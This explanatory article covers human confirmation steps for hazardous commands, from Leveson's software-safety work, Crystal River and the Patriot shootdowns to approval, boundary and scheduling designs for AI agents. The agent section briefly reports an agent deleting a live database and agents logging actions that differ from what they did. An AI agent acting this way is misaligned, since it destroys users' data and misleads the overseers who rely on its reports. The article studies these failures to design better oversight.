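# Human confirmation before dangerous commands, and the independent information the person needs

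## What a confirmation step protects against

Computers open valves in power stations, release weapons, set the dose on medical pumps and move money between banks. Some of their commands do serious harm if sent by mistake. A *confirmation step* makes such a command wait until a person approves it. The idea comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for how a system could cause death, injury or destruction and tries to address those dangers during design.

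Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, set out the idea in a 1986 survey, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*. She proposed that designers limit the authority of software so that certain commands take effect only after a *positive input*, meaning a deliberate act by a person rather than silence. She also argued that the person needs a source of information besides the computer, because someone who knows only what the computer reports cannot tell when the report is wrong.

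A companion report, *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986), explains the reason for such a limit. Safety-critical systems are often required to fail no more than about once in a thousand years. Software engineers could not guarantee or even measure that level of reliability, and the available evidence indicated that real software fell short of it by orders of magnitude. If nobody can prevent every failure, it makes sense to work backward from the few that would do the most harm and block those.

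A *hazardous command* is one that can cause serious harm, or remove a protection against it, if a machine executes it by mistake, out of order or wrongly. *Inadvertent activation* is the execution of a command that nobody intended, whether through a software fault, a hardware fault or a slip of the hand. The *gate* is the mechanism that holds a command back until the positive input arrives, and the *reviewer* is the person who must confirm or refuse the command. In engineering, an *inhibit* is a single hardware or software barrier that must be removed before a hazardous function can operate. A gate may contain one or more inhibits.

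### Omission and commission

Software can do harm by failing to act (a fault of omission) or by acting when or how it should not (a fault of commission). Leveson's companion report includes both in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the events that could combine to cause it. The tree is for a hospital patient monitor, and the faults near the top include the computer failing to raise an alarm and the system wrongly reporting vital signs as outside their limits.

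A confirmation step does nothing about the missing alarm, because it only holds back commands and here there is no command. Leveson's list of five software control faults shows how much a confirmation step doesn't protect against.

| Fault in Leveson's list | What arrives at the gate | What a confirmation step can do |
|---|---|---|
| A required function never runs | Nothing | Nothing |
| A function runs that nobody required, or under the wrong conditions | A wrong command | Stop it, if the reviewer refuses |
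| Timing or sequence goes wrong | A command out of turn, or none | Stop a command that comes too early; make a late one later |
| The software does not recognise a hazardous condition | Nothing | Nothing |
| The software responds wrongly to a hazardous condition | A wrong command | Stop it, though the hazard remains |

A confirmation step doesn't protect against a missing command to stop. A pump that can't start without human confirmation can still run all night if the software never sends the stop command. Leveson counts failing to cease an operation on time as a function that software performs when it should not, which is physically right because the pump keeps running. For the confirmation step, however, it is an omission, because there is no command to confirm. The remedy is something like a watchdog timer, which acts when an expected signal doesn't arrive.

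### Spurious commands and wrong recommendations

Faults of commission divide again, and almost everything about the design of a confirmation step depends on this division.

A *spurious command* is one that software issues without anyone having asked for it, for example because a loop runs twice or a test message reaches live equipment. A reliable confirmation step may be enough to stop it, since the command can't proceed without approval and the reviewer only needs to know whether anyone intended it, which they often already know. The hard part is engineering the system so that the software can't give the approval itself. A common approach is two-step commanding, where one message arms a function and a separate message triggers it.

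In a *wrong recommendation*, software proposes an action for false reasons. The confirmation step can work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident, because the reviewer finds the reasons convincing and approves. It helps only if the reviewer can find out that the reasons are false. Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, suggests that this is the more common route to disaster. According to Leveson, accidents involving computers and people most often occur when the controller's model of the process does not match its actual state. In one of her examples, flight software registers a stall when the aircraft is flying normally, and endangers the aircraft by trying to escape the stall. Even if the pilot had to approve the recovery manoeuvre first, a pilot with no other evidence about the aircraft's state would have every reason to approve it.

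If a share *w* of commands is wrong, and the reviewer refuses a share *c* of those wrong commands (the *catch rate*), then the share of all commands that are wrong and get through is *w*(1 − *c*). If software goes wrong once in a hundred commands, and the reviewer misses one wrong command in a hundred, one command in ten thousand does harm. But *c* has to describe how the reviewer performs when the software is wrong. If one broken sensor feeds both the software and the reviewer's screen, *c* may be close to zero, and the confirmation step barely reduces the accident rate. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, one fault that defeats two protections at once. The *independent source* that Leveson's second half requires is information that the same fault would not make wrong.

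Even with good information, a person may fail to catch a dangerous command. People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it (*habituation*), and they tend to follow a computer's recommendation despite conflicting evidence or without looking at other evidence (*automation bias*). Both can lower *c* even when the correct information is clearly visible.

### Crystal River, February 1980

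Leveson's survey describes an incident on 26 February 1980 at Crystal River Unit 3, a nuclear reactor in Florida, in which an operator noticed the computer's error and closed a valve by hand. The official record supports this account and adds useful details.

The main source is *Information Notice No.80-10* (1980), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to reactor operators ten days after the incident. At 14:23:21, with the reactor at full power, a short circuit cut a 24-volt supply to the plant's non-nuclear instruments, which provided readings such as coolant temperature and flow.

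As the power failed, signal monitors changed state and a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit opened. High pressure had not triggered it and nobody had requested it, so in the terms above this was a spurious command.

Meanwhile the reading for average coolant temperature dropped falsely to 570°F, and the automatic control system withdrew control rods to warm the coolant. Reactor power climbed to 103% before a limit stopped it. The same system also received false low readings for coolant flow and for the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor, so it cut the feedwater, which carries away the reactor's heat, to almost nothing. Pressure rose, and the reactor shut itself down 14 seconds after the short circuit. The control system withdrew the rods and cut the feedwater because of false readings, though it did not recommend either action to anyone first.

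If each command had required confirmation, the relief valve would have stayed shut as long as the reviewer did nothing. Keeping the rods in would have required the reviewer to doubt a gauge that read 570°F, and the reviewer would have had little reason to do so if the gauge drew on the same dead power supply as the control system. A confirmation step without independent information would probably have stopped the valve fault but probably not the rod fault, even though the same short circuit caused both.

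*OPE Evaluation of the Impact of Post TMI-2 NRC Requirements* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum to the Commission from its policy evaluation office, notes that the plant had not yet installed a control room instrument that showed the relief valve's position from the flow downstream. But the valve discharges into a drain tank, and at 14:25:50 a high-level alarm sounded for that tank. Pressure in the cooling circuit was also falling. Based on these two signs, the operator closed the block valve, a second valve that isolates the first. The alarm was useful because the false temperature readings had no effect on how full the tank was.

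This step took 2 minutes 29 seconds. Hanrahan says the corresponding step took about two and a half hours at Three Mile Island, where a similar valve had stuck open eleven months earlier, and that the slow response contributed directly to the severity of that accident. He credits the faster response to training that the regulator required after Three Mile Island. The case is good evidence that an operator with an outside clue can overrule a machine, but this operator had been trained for nearly this exact fault.

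The Commission traced the event to a misaligned circuit card, so "the computer's error" is also a loose description. The card served a saturation meter, which shows how far the coolant is from boiling. The regulator had just required this meter in response to Three Mile Island. According to Hanrahan, the technician could not see the pins while pushing the card in, and the short circuit appeared about two weeks later. The control system then worked as designed but with false inputs, so more thorough testing of its logic would not have found the misaligned card.

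The operator's other decision, which gets less attention, was to leave the emergency pumps running. They had started automatically at 14:26:41 and forced about 1,100 gallons a minute into the cooling circuit. Turning them off was a hazardous command because it would have removed a protection. With roughly 70% of the non-nuclear instrumentation dead or inaccurate, the operator judged that there was too little reliable information to justify it. The Commission thought this decision was correct, although the pumps filled the system completely, a safety valve lifted, and about 43,000 gallons of coolant spilled into the containment building. (The Commission's summary attributes the burst seal on the drain tank to the safety valve, but its timeline puts the first sign of the burst six minutes before that valve lifted, so the relief valve had probably already caused it.) At Three Mile Island the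 operators had throttled the same kind of pumps after four and a half minutes, and the core lost coolant that it needed.

### Where confirmation stands among other safeguards

Crystal River had no confirmation step on the relief valve. The operator there was supervising a running system, which is a different safeguard. If the person does nothing, a confirmation step holds the command back, whereas a supervised system carries on until someone notices a problem and intervenes. One way to intervene is an emergency stop, a single act that halts whatever is under way. Supervision has the advantage that a supervisor can notice an omission. Its weakness is that harm may begin before anyone intervenes. An operator can still close a valve that has been open for two and a half minutes, but can't recall a bomb after releasing it.

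Safety engineers would rather avoid depending on a person at all. Their order of preference is to remove a hazard, failing that to prevent it from arising, then to control it, and only then to warn people about it. In the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, the list has five ranks, in order of decreasing effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
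2. Alter the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the accident sequence.
4. Provide warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* (2023), a sales page for the standard, lists a version amended in September 2023 as current, so anyone working under a contract should check the wording in that version.

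The parts of a confirmation step fall in different ranks of this list. The gate is an engineered feature, which belongs in the third rank, while the reviewer's judgement depends on displays, procedures and training, which belong in the fourth and fifth. A step that blocks the command until someone approves it, but relies on telling that person to be careful, is therefore weaker than it looks on a diagram, at least against wrong recommendations. The Department of Defense advises against relying on the fifth rank alone for hazards in its two gravest categories, which begin at outcomes such as permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million. It also rules that training and warnings cannot move a hazard into the "eliminated" class. The first question for a designer is whether the software needs the power to issue the command at all. If it doesn't, removing that power is safer than adding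 a prompt.

### The price of a gate

Leveson's survey also describes a conflict between reliability and safety. A reliable system does what its users want every time they want it, while a safe system does no harm. The two often go together, but a barrier to unwanted actions also impedes wanted ones. For example, a confirmation step on the relief valve would have prevented the spurious opening at Crystal River, but it would also keep the valve closed when pressure really is too high, until somebody presses a button.

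A similar trade-off already existed at the time. Relief valves of this type tended to stick open, so after Three Mile Island the regulator reversed the settings so that the reactor would shut down at a lower pressure than the one that opened the valve. Hanrahan objected that this put extra demands on the shutdown system, which he wanted to keep as a last line of defence, and asked the Commission to re-evaluate the change. Closing the block valve also had a drawback, since it left only the safety valves to relieve pressure, and these passed water although they were designed for steam.

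For a confirmation step the cost takes the form of delay and of *false refusal*, the refusal of a command that was correct and wanted. A rough test of whether a gate is worth having is

*w* · *c* · *H* > (1 − *w*) · *f* · *L* + *D*

where *H* is the harm that one wrong command does, *f* the share of good commands that the reviewer refuses, *L* the loss from each such refusal, and *D* the average cost of the wait. Take some invented figures: one command in a thousand is wrong and would cost $10 million, while the reviewer refuses one good command in a hundred at a loss of $10,000 each. With a catch rate of 90%, the gate saves about $9,000 per command against roughly $100 in false refusals. With a catch rate of 1%, it saves about $100, and the delay makes it a net loss. And where a refusal or a delay is itself catastrophic, as it could be for a relief valve on an overpressured vessel, even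 an excellent reviewer may not justify the gate, and the designer has to go back up the list and change the valve.

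## Choosing which commands need confirmation

Requiring confirmation is worthwhile for only some commands, so a designer has to decide command by command. This takes a list of hazardous commands and a way to narrow it to those for which asking a person is the best protection available.

### From hazards to a list of commands

Analysts use a hazard analysis to choose which commands need confirmation. They start with the outcomes they want to avoid, such as a burst vessel or a patient who receives ten times the right dose. They trace each outcome back through the events that could cause it, often with a fault tree like Leveson's for the patient monitor. Whenever a branch includes a command that software can send, they add that command to the list. This takes longer than scanning the menu for commands that look dangerous, but scanning tends to miss dangerous commands with harmless names.

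*Hazardous Commands*, part of NASA's software engineering handbook, defines a command as hazardous if its execution could lead to a critical or catastrophic hazard. A command also qualifies if it only weakens the control of a hazard, by removing an inhibit or by reducing the number of failures the system can tolerate.

Commands that only remove an inhibit are easy to overlook because they have little visible effect. Suppose a thruster fires only when three valves are open. The command that opens the first valve doesn't fire the thruster, and an operator who sends it by mistake may notice only a changed status light. After that, however, two faults are enough to fire the thruster instead of three. Stopping the emergency pumps at Crystal River should need confirmation for the same reason, and so should commands on an office network that switch off backups or widen an account's permissions.

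NASA also counts commands that one piece of software sends to another. A list compiled from the operator's screen is therefore incomplete and may omit some of the most dangerous commands.

Software can reject some commands before they reach a person. NASA advises that software first check a hazardous command's prerequisites, including the system's mode, the order of commands and whether each parameter is in range. If a check fails, the software should reject the command and alert the crew or ground operators. A valve command sent in the wrong mode is always an error, so software can refuse it without asking a reviewer. Reviewers can then focus on commands that pass these checks but may still be mistakes.

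### Severity, reversal, frequency and time

Whether a command needs confirmation depends partly on how much harm it could do. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense puts death, permanent total disability and losses of $10 million or more in the most severe category, and losses under $100,000 in the least severe. The rating should reflect the command's worst credible result, which may be much worse than the usual one. A command that deletes a folder usually removes unneeded files, but with the wrong folder name it can delete a company's accounts.

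A command can be reversible even when the harm it causes is not. An operator can close a valve that was opened by mistake, but that doesn't put the coolant back. Reversibility also depends on what else has happened. Someone can restore a deleted file as long as a backup exists. Analysts who rate each command on its own will miss that destroying the backup changes the rating of every later deletion.

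How often a command comes up in normal work matters because people pay less attention to prompts as they repeat. A crew that fires a thruster twice a year can study each request, but an operator who gets a request every minute can't. If a command is both hazardous and frequent, it is probably too broad. For example, a medical pump that requires confirmation of every dose could instead require it only for doses outside the drug's normal range.

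The last question is how long the command can be delayed without causing harm. Most commands can wait long enough for a person to confirm them, but a limit of seconds or minutes can rule out a confirmation step.

### How much stands between the software and the harm

Engineers can't judge how carefully to treat a piece of software from severity alone, because other safeguards may prevent the accident. LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, explains that MIL-STD-882E combines severity with how much control the software has over the hardware, since nobody can estimate failure rates for software as they can for hardware. Each combination of a severity and one of the standard's five software control categories gives a criticality index, where 1 requires the most work.

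| Software control category | What stands between the software and the harm | Index if the harm is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing that could detect a fault and step in safely | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms with time to intervene, or an operator who must act at once on what the software displays | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | A person or another system must complete the command, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition | 2 |
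| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, they may skip the code analysis. A confirmation step can therefore save a project a good deal of work by moving software from the first or second category into the third.

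A confirmation prompt alone isn't enough to move software into the third category. That category also requires redundant, independent mechanisms, and a reviewer who sees only the software's own display doesn't count as one. If a fault can corrupt both the command and the display, the software still belongs in one of the first two categories, no matter how many times the reviewer has to confirm. Leveson similarly calls for a source of information besides the computer.

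### When something else works better

For many commands on the list, another safeguard protects better than a prompt and costs less attention.

An outright ban suits commands that could do great harm and that the task never needs. It works even if nobody notices a mistake. It fails when people turn out to need the command and find a way round the ban, so the designer should first check whether anyone has a legitimate use for it.

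A restricted environment limits what a wrong command can reach. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands themselves. The innermost limit isolates the running program, and further limits cover the files it can touch, its network access, the rate of its requests to other services and its budget. Each limit holds even if the agent behaves unexpectedly. The limits also make the agent less capable. For example, an agent without network access can't download what it needs.

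Undo works where someone will notice the mistake and can reverse it before it does harm. Moving a file to a recycle bin is safer than asking "Are you sure?", because people often realise only afterwards that they deleted the wrong file. Undo can't reverse a disclosure, such as a confidential message that its recipients have already read.

A delay helps when people are likely to notice the mistake without looking for it. Amazon's key management service, for instance, waits at least seven days before it destroys an encryption key, and during that time any program that still needs the key will fail and draw attention to the error. A delay is weaker than a confirmation step in that the command goes ahead if nobody objects.

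A confirmation step is the right choice for commands that are occasionally necessary, could do serious and lasting harm, and are correct or not depending on something a person can find out but a rule can't.

### Time as a limit

The reviewer also needs enough time. Delaying a command is harmless if nothing depends on it, but a protective command, such as opening a relief valve, can't wait indefinitely. The designer needs to compare how long the command can wait with how long a person needs to judge it.

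Chemical plants have the most specific numbers for this. Their engineers use the term *independent protection layer* (IPL) for a safeguard that they may count separately in a risk calculation because no single failure disables both it and another safeguard. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out when an operator's response to an alarm qualifies. Its authors work for a process-safety consultancy that sells this kind of analysis, but they draw on the industry's standard guidelines.

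A qualifying response gets a failure probability of 0.1, meaning that the operator fails at most one time in ten. The site must give operators a written guide for the response, train them in it, check regularly that they succeed, and audit those checks. The operator also can't count as protection against their own error, because whatever caused the first mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still affect the second decision. By the same rule, asking a person who typed a wrong command to confirm it adds little protection.

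The time rules are based on the *maximum allowable response time*, which runs from the moment a reading crosses its limit until no action can prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues want it to be more than 5 minutes if the operator can find the fault from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. The operator must notice the problem, decide what to do and act within this time. Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for the decision alone in a simple process and 10 in a complex one. If the operator has less than 15 minutes in total, expert judgement is not enough to justify the figure of 0.1, and the site has to calculate or measure it. The site can't claim any credit for an operator's response to a fault that nobody has seen before.

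These allowances go back to 1983 data on nuclear control rooms, which suggest a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if the operator has at least 10 minutes, and 99% with 40 minutes. Bridges and colleagues also report 98 drills on twelve alarms at three companies. The operators took between 2.2 and 7.0 minutes on average, depending on the alarm, and every response was correct and in time. But each drill began when someone handed the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm themselves.

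A failure probability of 0.1 means the reviewer catches 90% of problems, which is probably too optimistic for a confirmation step. Unlike an alarm, which signals that something is wrong, a confirmation prompt appears whether or not there is a problem, so the reviewer has to recognize that a problem exists before diagnosing it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews get far less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading for the battery. The soldiers sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got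 no reply. They had about one minute to decide.

Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

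In the Tornado case a person decided to fire, so the engagement already had something like a confirmation step. It failed because the soldiers had no good way to find out in a minute that the classification was wrong. Refusing was also dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. The British board of inquiry thought that if the soldiers had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they couldn't have known that. Remedies outside the decision itself were more promising. The board found the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew more of the surrounding air traffic.

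### What US policy requires for autonomous weapons

US policy doesn't require a person to confirm each shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023, requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that fits every situation. By that reading, a person can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

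Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* compares the Pentagon's three levels of autonomy with academics' terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is the closest of the three to a confirmation step. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon needs no further human involvement after someone activates it.

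Breaking Defense reports that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it goes into service, though the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need. The Department of Defense exempts some operator-supervised systems from these reviews, including those that defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. For these systems, which do much the same job as the Patriot batteries did in 2003, the policy relies on supervision and testing.

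In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Anyone who has to comply with the directive should therefore check for a version later than 2023. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the order as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft law that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. But the bill doesn't spell out what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

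### Actions, plans and boundaries for AI agents

AI agents bring back the problem of frequency, because one agent can issue hundreds of commands in an hour, most of them harmless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Fifteen ask users to approve individual actions, and 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders or network addresses the agent may reach. Fourteen accept written policies, but these are often plain-language instructions that the agent itself has to interpret and follow. If the agent gets such an instruction wrong, the policy can't block the command.

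Approving each action separately lets the reviewer see the actual command just before it runs, but it produces too many prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to reorganise a program's login code and then faces dozens of prompts, one for each changed file and each command.

A user can instead approve the whole plan before work starts. Reviewing the plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, and it is the best chance to spot harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use commercial agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the action it carried out. One agent logged "click July 4th" while the screen showed 9 July. Agents also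 change their plans as they work. Approving a plan therefore can't replace confirming each hazardous command in it.

With boundaries, the agent works freely inside a set area and asks for confirmation only before leaving it. This removes most prompts, and the ones that remain tend to matter more. Safety then depends on where the boundary is set, because nobody checks what the agent does inside it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live systems during a development task. Boundaries also tend to widen over time, since users click "always allow" and rarely take a permission back.

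A sensible arrangement is to let most of the work proceed within set boundaries, but exclude every command on the hazard list and require a separate confirmation for each. For long tasks, reviewing the plan is also worthwhile, mainly to catch misunderstandings.

### Scheduling checks to save time

Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of when to ask as a scheduling problem. Their user checks steps the agent has already carried out. If the result is wrong, the user goes back to the last step they know was right, checks each later step until they find the first error, and corrects it. The agent then repeats the work from there.

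Let *i* be the last step that the user has checked and *j* the next step at which the agent will stop and ask. If every step takes equally long and succeeds with the same probability *p*, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*₁ + *p*^(*j* − *i*) · *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) · (1 − *p*) · [(*m* − *i*) · *t*₂ + *t*₃ + (*j* − *m* + 1) · *t*₄ + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first error could occur. The user needs *t*₁ to check the result, *t*₂ to inspect one step and *t*₃ to explain a correction, and the agent needs *t*₄ to repeat one step. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task after step *j*. The second term covers the case where everything up to *j* is right, and the sum covers the cases where something is wrong. A computer can start at the end of the task, work backward and pick the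 *j* that gives the shortest time from each point. The full version allows a different accuracy and different times for each step.

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 participants supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The time saving came almost entirely from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

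The comparison used only trials that contained an error, so it doesn't measure the burden of the checks when the agent makes no errors. The simulated agents had a success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step. With a more reliable agent, fewer checks would be worthwhile.

The bigger problem for hazardous commands is that the formula minimises time and leaves out harm. Suppose a step that deletes customer records goes wrong once in a thousand times and takes ten seconds to repeat. The expected time lost to repeating it is a hundredth of a second, so the formula gives almost no reason to schedule a check there. The check would also come too late, because it follows the step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can be irreversible and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. Their schedule is useful for catching wasted work, and a designer can use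 it alongside required confirmation before commands on the hazard list.

### Three prompts in 300 actions

Take an invented session in which an agent updates the software of an online shop and tidies its database, using 300 actions. Huang and Zhou recommend a fixed order for sorting them. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow one, and whatever neither kind covers goes to a person. They base the rules on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. Applied to this session, with the other safeguards included, the sorting might look like this:

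| Action | Number | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files and run tests on a copy of the code | 214 | Allow | The copy has no access to the live shop |
| Edit files in the copy | 61 | Allow | Earlier versions remain available |
| Download software packages | 12 | Allow from an approved list | Anything else stays blocked |
| Change a test database | 5 | Allow | An automatic copy can restore it |
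| Read the payment system's passwords | 3 | Ban | The task doesn't need them |
| Release the new version to customers | 1 | Allow, a few customers at a time | The old version can return within a minute |
| Email 4,000 customers about the update | 1 | Hold for an hour | Staff receive a copy and can cancel it |
| Delete old orders from the live database | 1 | Confirm | A wrong date could erase current orders |
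| Change the structure of the live database | 1 | Confirm | Restoring a backup would lose orders placed since |
| Switch off the nightly backup | 1 | Confirm | It removes a protection from everything that follows |

If one action in 500 is wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones, a prompt for a file edit that would cost $50 to repair saves 9 cents on average. Ten seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour costs 17 cents, so the prompt loses money even before counting correct edits that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Deleting the wrong orders might cost $2 million. At the same rates, a prompt before that deletion saves $3,600 on average, and five minutes of careful checking costs $5. Asking about all 300 actions for ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, while three careful checks would take 15.

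The 214 harmless actions are harmless only because of the restricted environment. A test script could contain a line that deletes live orders, and a rule that recognises the command as "run tests" would let it through. To block that route, the copy of the code must have no password for the live database.

Even the third prompt may be unnecessary. If the agent would turn off the backup only because it slows down the database change, the designer can forbid the command and schedule the change for when no backup is running.

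## Building a gate that software cannot open alone

The simplest confirmation prompt is a few lines of code in the same program that issues the command. If that program malfunctions, it may skip the prompt or record an approval that nobody gave. A gate protects against software faults only if it still blocks unapproved commands when that program fails.

*Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of a space station airlock, where opening the outer door too early could kill people. Suppose the door's motor runs only if a switch connects its power and a drive signal then starts it. The disconnected power and the missing drive signal are two inhibits.

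### Before the request

The computer should start with the motor's power off and no approval on record. NASA's *SWE-134*, a list of design rules for safety-critical software, requires a known safe state at every start and restart. If the computer crashed between approval and execution, then restarted and carried on where it left off, it might open the door based on an approval given under different conditions. The *Software System Safety Handbook* (Alberico, Bozarth and colleagues, 1999), a guide for the US armed services, also calls for a test at power-up to verify that the system is in its safe state.

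When a crew member asks to open the door, the software first checks that the inner door is closed and that the pressure in the airlock matches the pressure outside. Williams counts at least three sensors for this, one on the inner door and two for pressure.

A prerequisite check that can never fail is useless, and people may not notice. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, illustrates this with a fictional missile defence system based on an analysis of the real American one. Its fire control computer could enable a launch station only while it had at least one active track, meaning a target that it was following. Operators chose the rules for declaring a track inactive and could switch them all off. Old tracks then stayed active indefinitely, so the check always passed, and one mistaken operator entry would enable the launch station with no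 threat in the sky, even though every component worked as specified. Designers should deliberately make each check fail at least once in every configuration that operators can select.

### Arm, then execute

If the checks pass, the crew member sends two commands. The first arms the door by connecting the motor's power, and the second executes the request by sending the drive signal. The two-step design follows from NASA's rule that no single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard. A single stray message can connect the power or send a drive signal to an unpowered motor, but it can't open the door.

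SWE-134 also requires at least two independent operator actions to override a software function. That rule covers only overrides, but Alberico and colleagues ask for two or more unique operator actions before any potentially hazardous function, and want the software to check the order of those actions. To make the actions independent, NASA suggests using different input devices, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or separate windows. Two taps on the same spot give much weaker protection, since a nervous operator or a faulty screen can produce both.

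Operators may undo this protection to save time. If they write a script that sends both commands, one keystroke can again open the door. NASA's *HR-33*, a rule for spacecraft that carry people, requires the system to survive at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, and its rationale rules out scripts that combine separate commands. That passage covers commands that disable a function the crew depends on, such as life support. If the backup is already running, each control system needs its own shutdown command. If the backup starts only after the main system stops, shutting down the main system takes two commands. The objection to scripts applies equally to a door.

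A companion rule, NASA's *HR-34*, requires the same tolerance after any single system failure, because people make more mistakes while dealing with a fault. It recommends that the operator first confirm the intent and the system then check that conditions are safe. This protects well against slips but less well against software faults, because one fault may skip both steps if the same program runs them.

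The separation therefore has to extend into the hardware. Alberico and colleagues say that when a function needs two or more safety-critical signals, they must not all come from the same register or buffer, which are small stores for data on its way in or out. Otherwise one corrupted value could both arm the door and open it. They also allow only one path through the code to a safety-critical function. A maintenance menu that can drive the motor directly would be a second path, and anyone who used it would bypass the gate.

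Cancelling should be easier than approving. Alberico and colleagues want the operator to be able to stop the process and return to a safe state with a single action.

### Order, expiry and the report

The gate should reject an execute command that arrives before the arm command. SWE-134 requires this wherever commands in the wrong order could cause a hazard. But commands don't always arrive in the order they were sent. In Leveson's missile defence example, the computer sends "fire enable" when it sees a threat and "fire disable" if the target turns out to be friendly. The two commands travel on different channels. If "fire enable" is delayed and arrives last, the launch station stays enabled against a friendly target. One remedy is to number the commands, so that the receiver can discard number 41 if it has already acted on number 42.

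While the door is armed, the crew needs a display showing the state of each inhibit. Alberico and colleagues require a similar display whenever someone has bypassed an interlock for a test, and the software must verify that the interlock is back before normal operation resumes. The display should use a sensor on the power switch, because a display that only repeats the last command will show "off" even when the switch has stuck on.

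An approval that nobody uses should expire. Suppose stray drive signals occur about once in 10,000 hours, and a crew member arms the door, gets called away and forgets about it. If the door stays armed for eight hours, the chance that it opens by itself is about 1 in 1,250. If the power disconnects after 30 seconds, the chance falls to about 1 in 1.2 million. Williams recommends setting a time limit wherever the software waits for a message, and checking again at the start of the next step that the limit hasn't passed.

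Finally, the gate reports what happened, again using a sensor reading. Sometimes no report arrives, and the software can't tell whether the command failed or only the report was lost. Many programs then try again. Williams considers this highly inadvisable for irreversible commands and compares it to a shop charging a card several times for one purchase. A second attempt should require a new approval.

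Retries also weaken the protection a reviewer provides. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of requests for a spurious command. If the software submits the request ten times and the reviewer judges each one independently, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A refusal should close the request, and the software shouldn't be able to reopen it.

### Why a single yes-or-no bit is weak

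The gate described so far relies on the computer's memory to hold the right values. A programmer might store the approval as a single bit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. NASA lists radiation, transmission errors and configuration errors among the things that can change memory by accident. If a charged particle turns that 0 into a 1, the computer will treat the command as approved even though nobody approved it.

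Adding more conditions doesn't solve this. Suppose the door opens only if the crew member has approved, the inner door is closed and the pressures match. The circuit combines these three results into one final bit that means "go". Williams points out that if the particle hits that bit, none of the conditions matter.

Software has two similar weaknesses. In what Williams calls a jump-ahead fault, a corrupted address makes the processor skip the checks and go straight to the instructions that open the door. In a wrong-path fault, the check runs correctly but the bit that holds its result flips, so the processor continues as if the check had passed.

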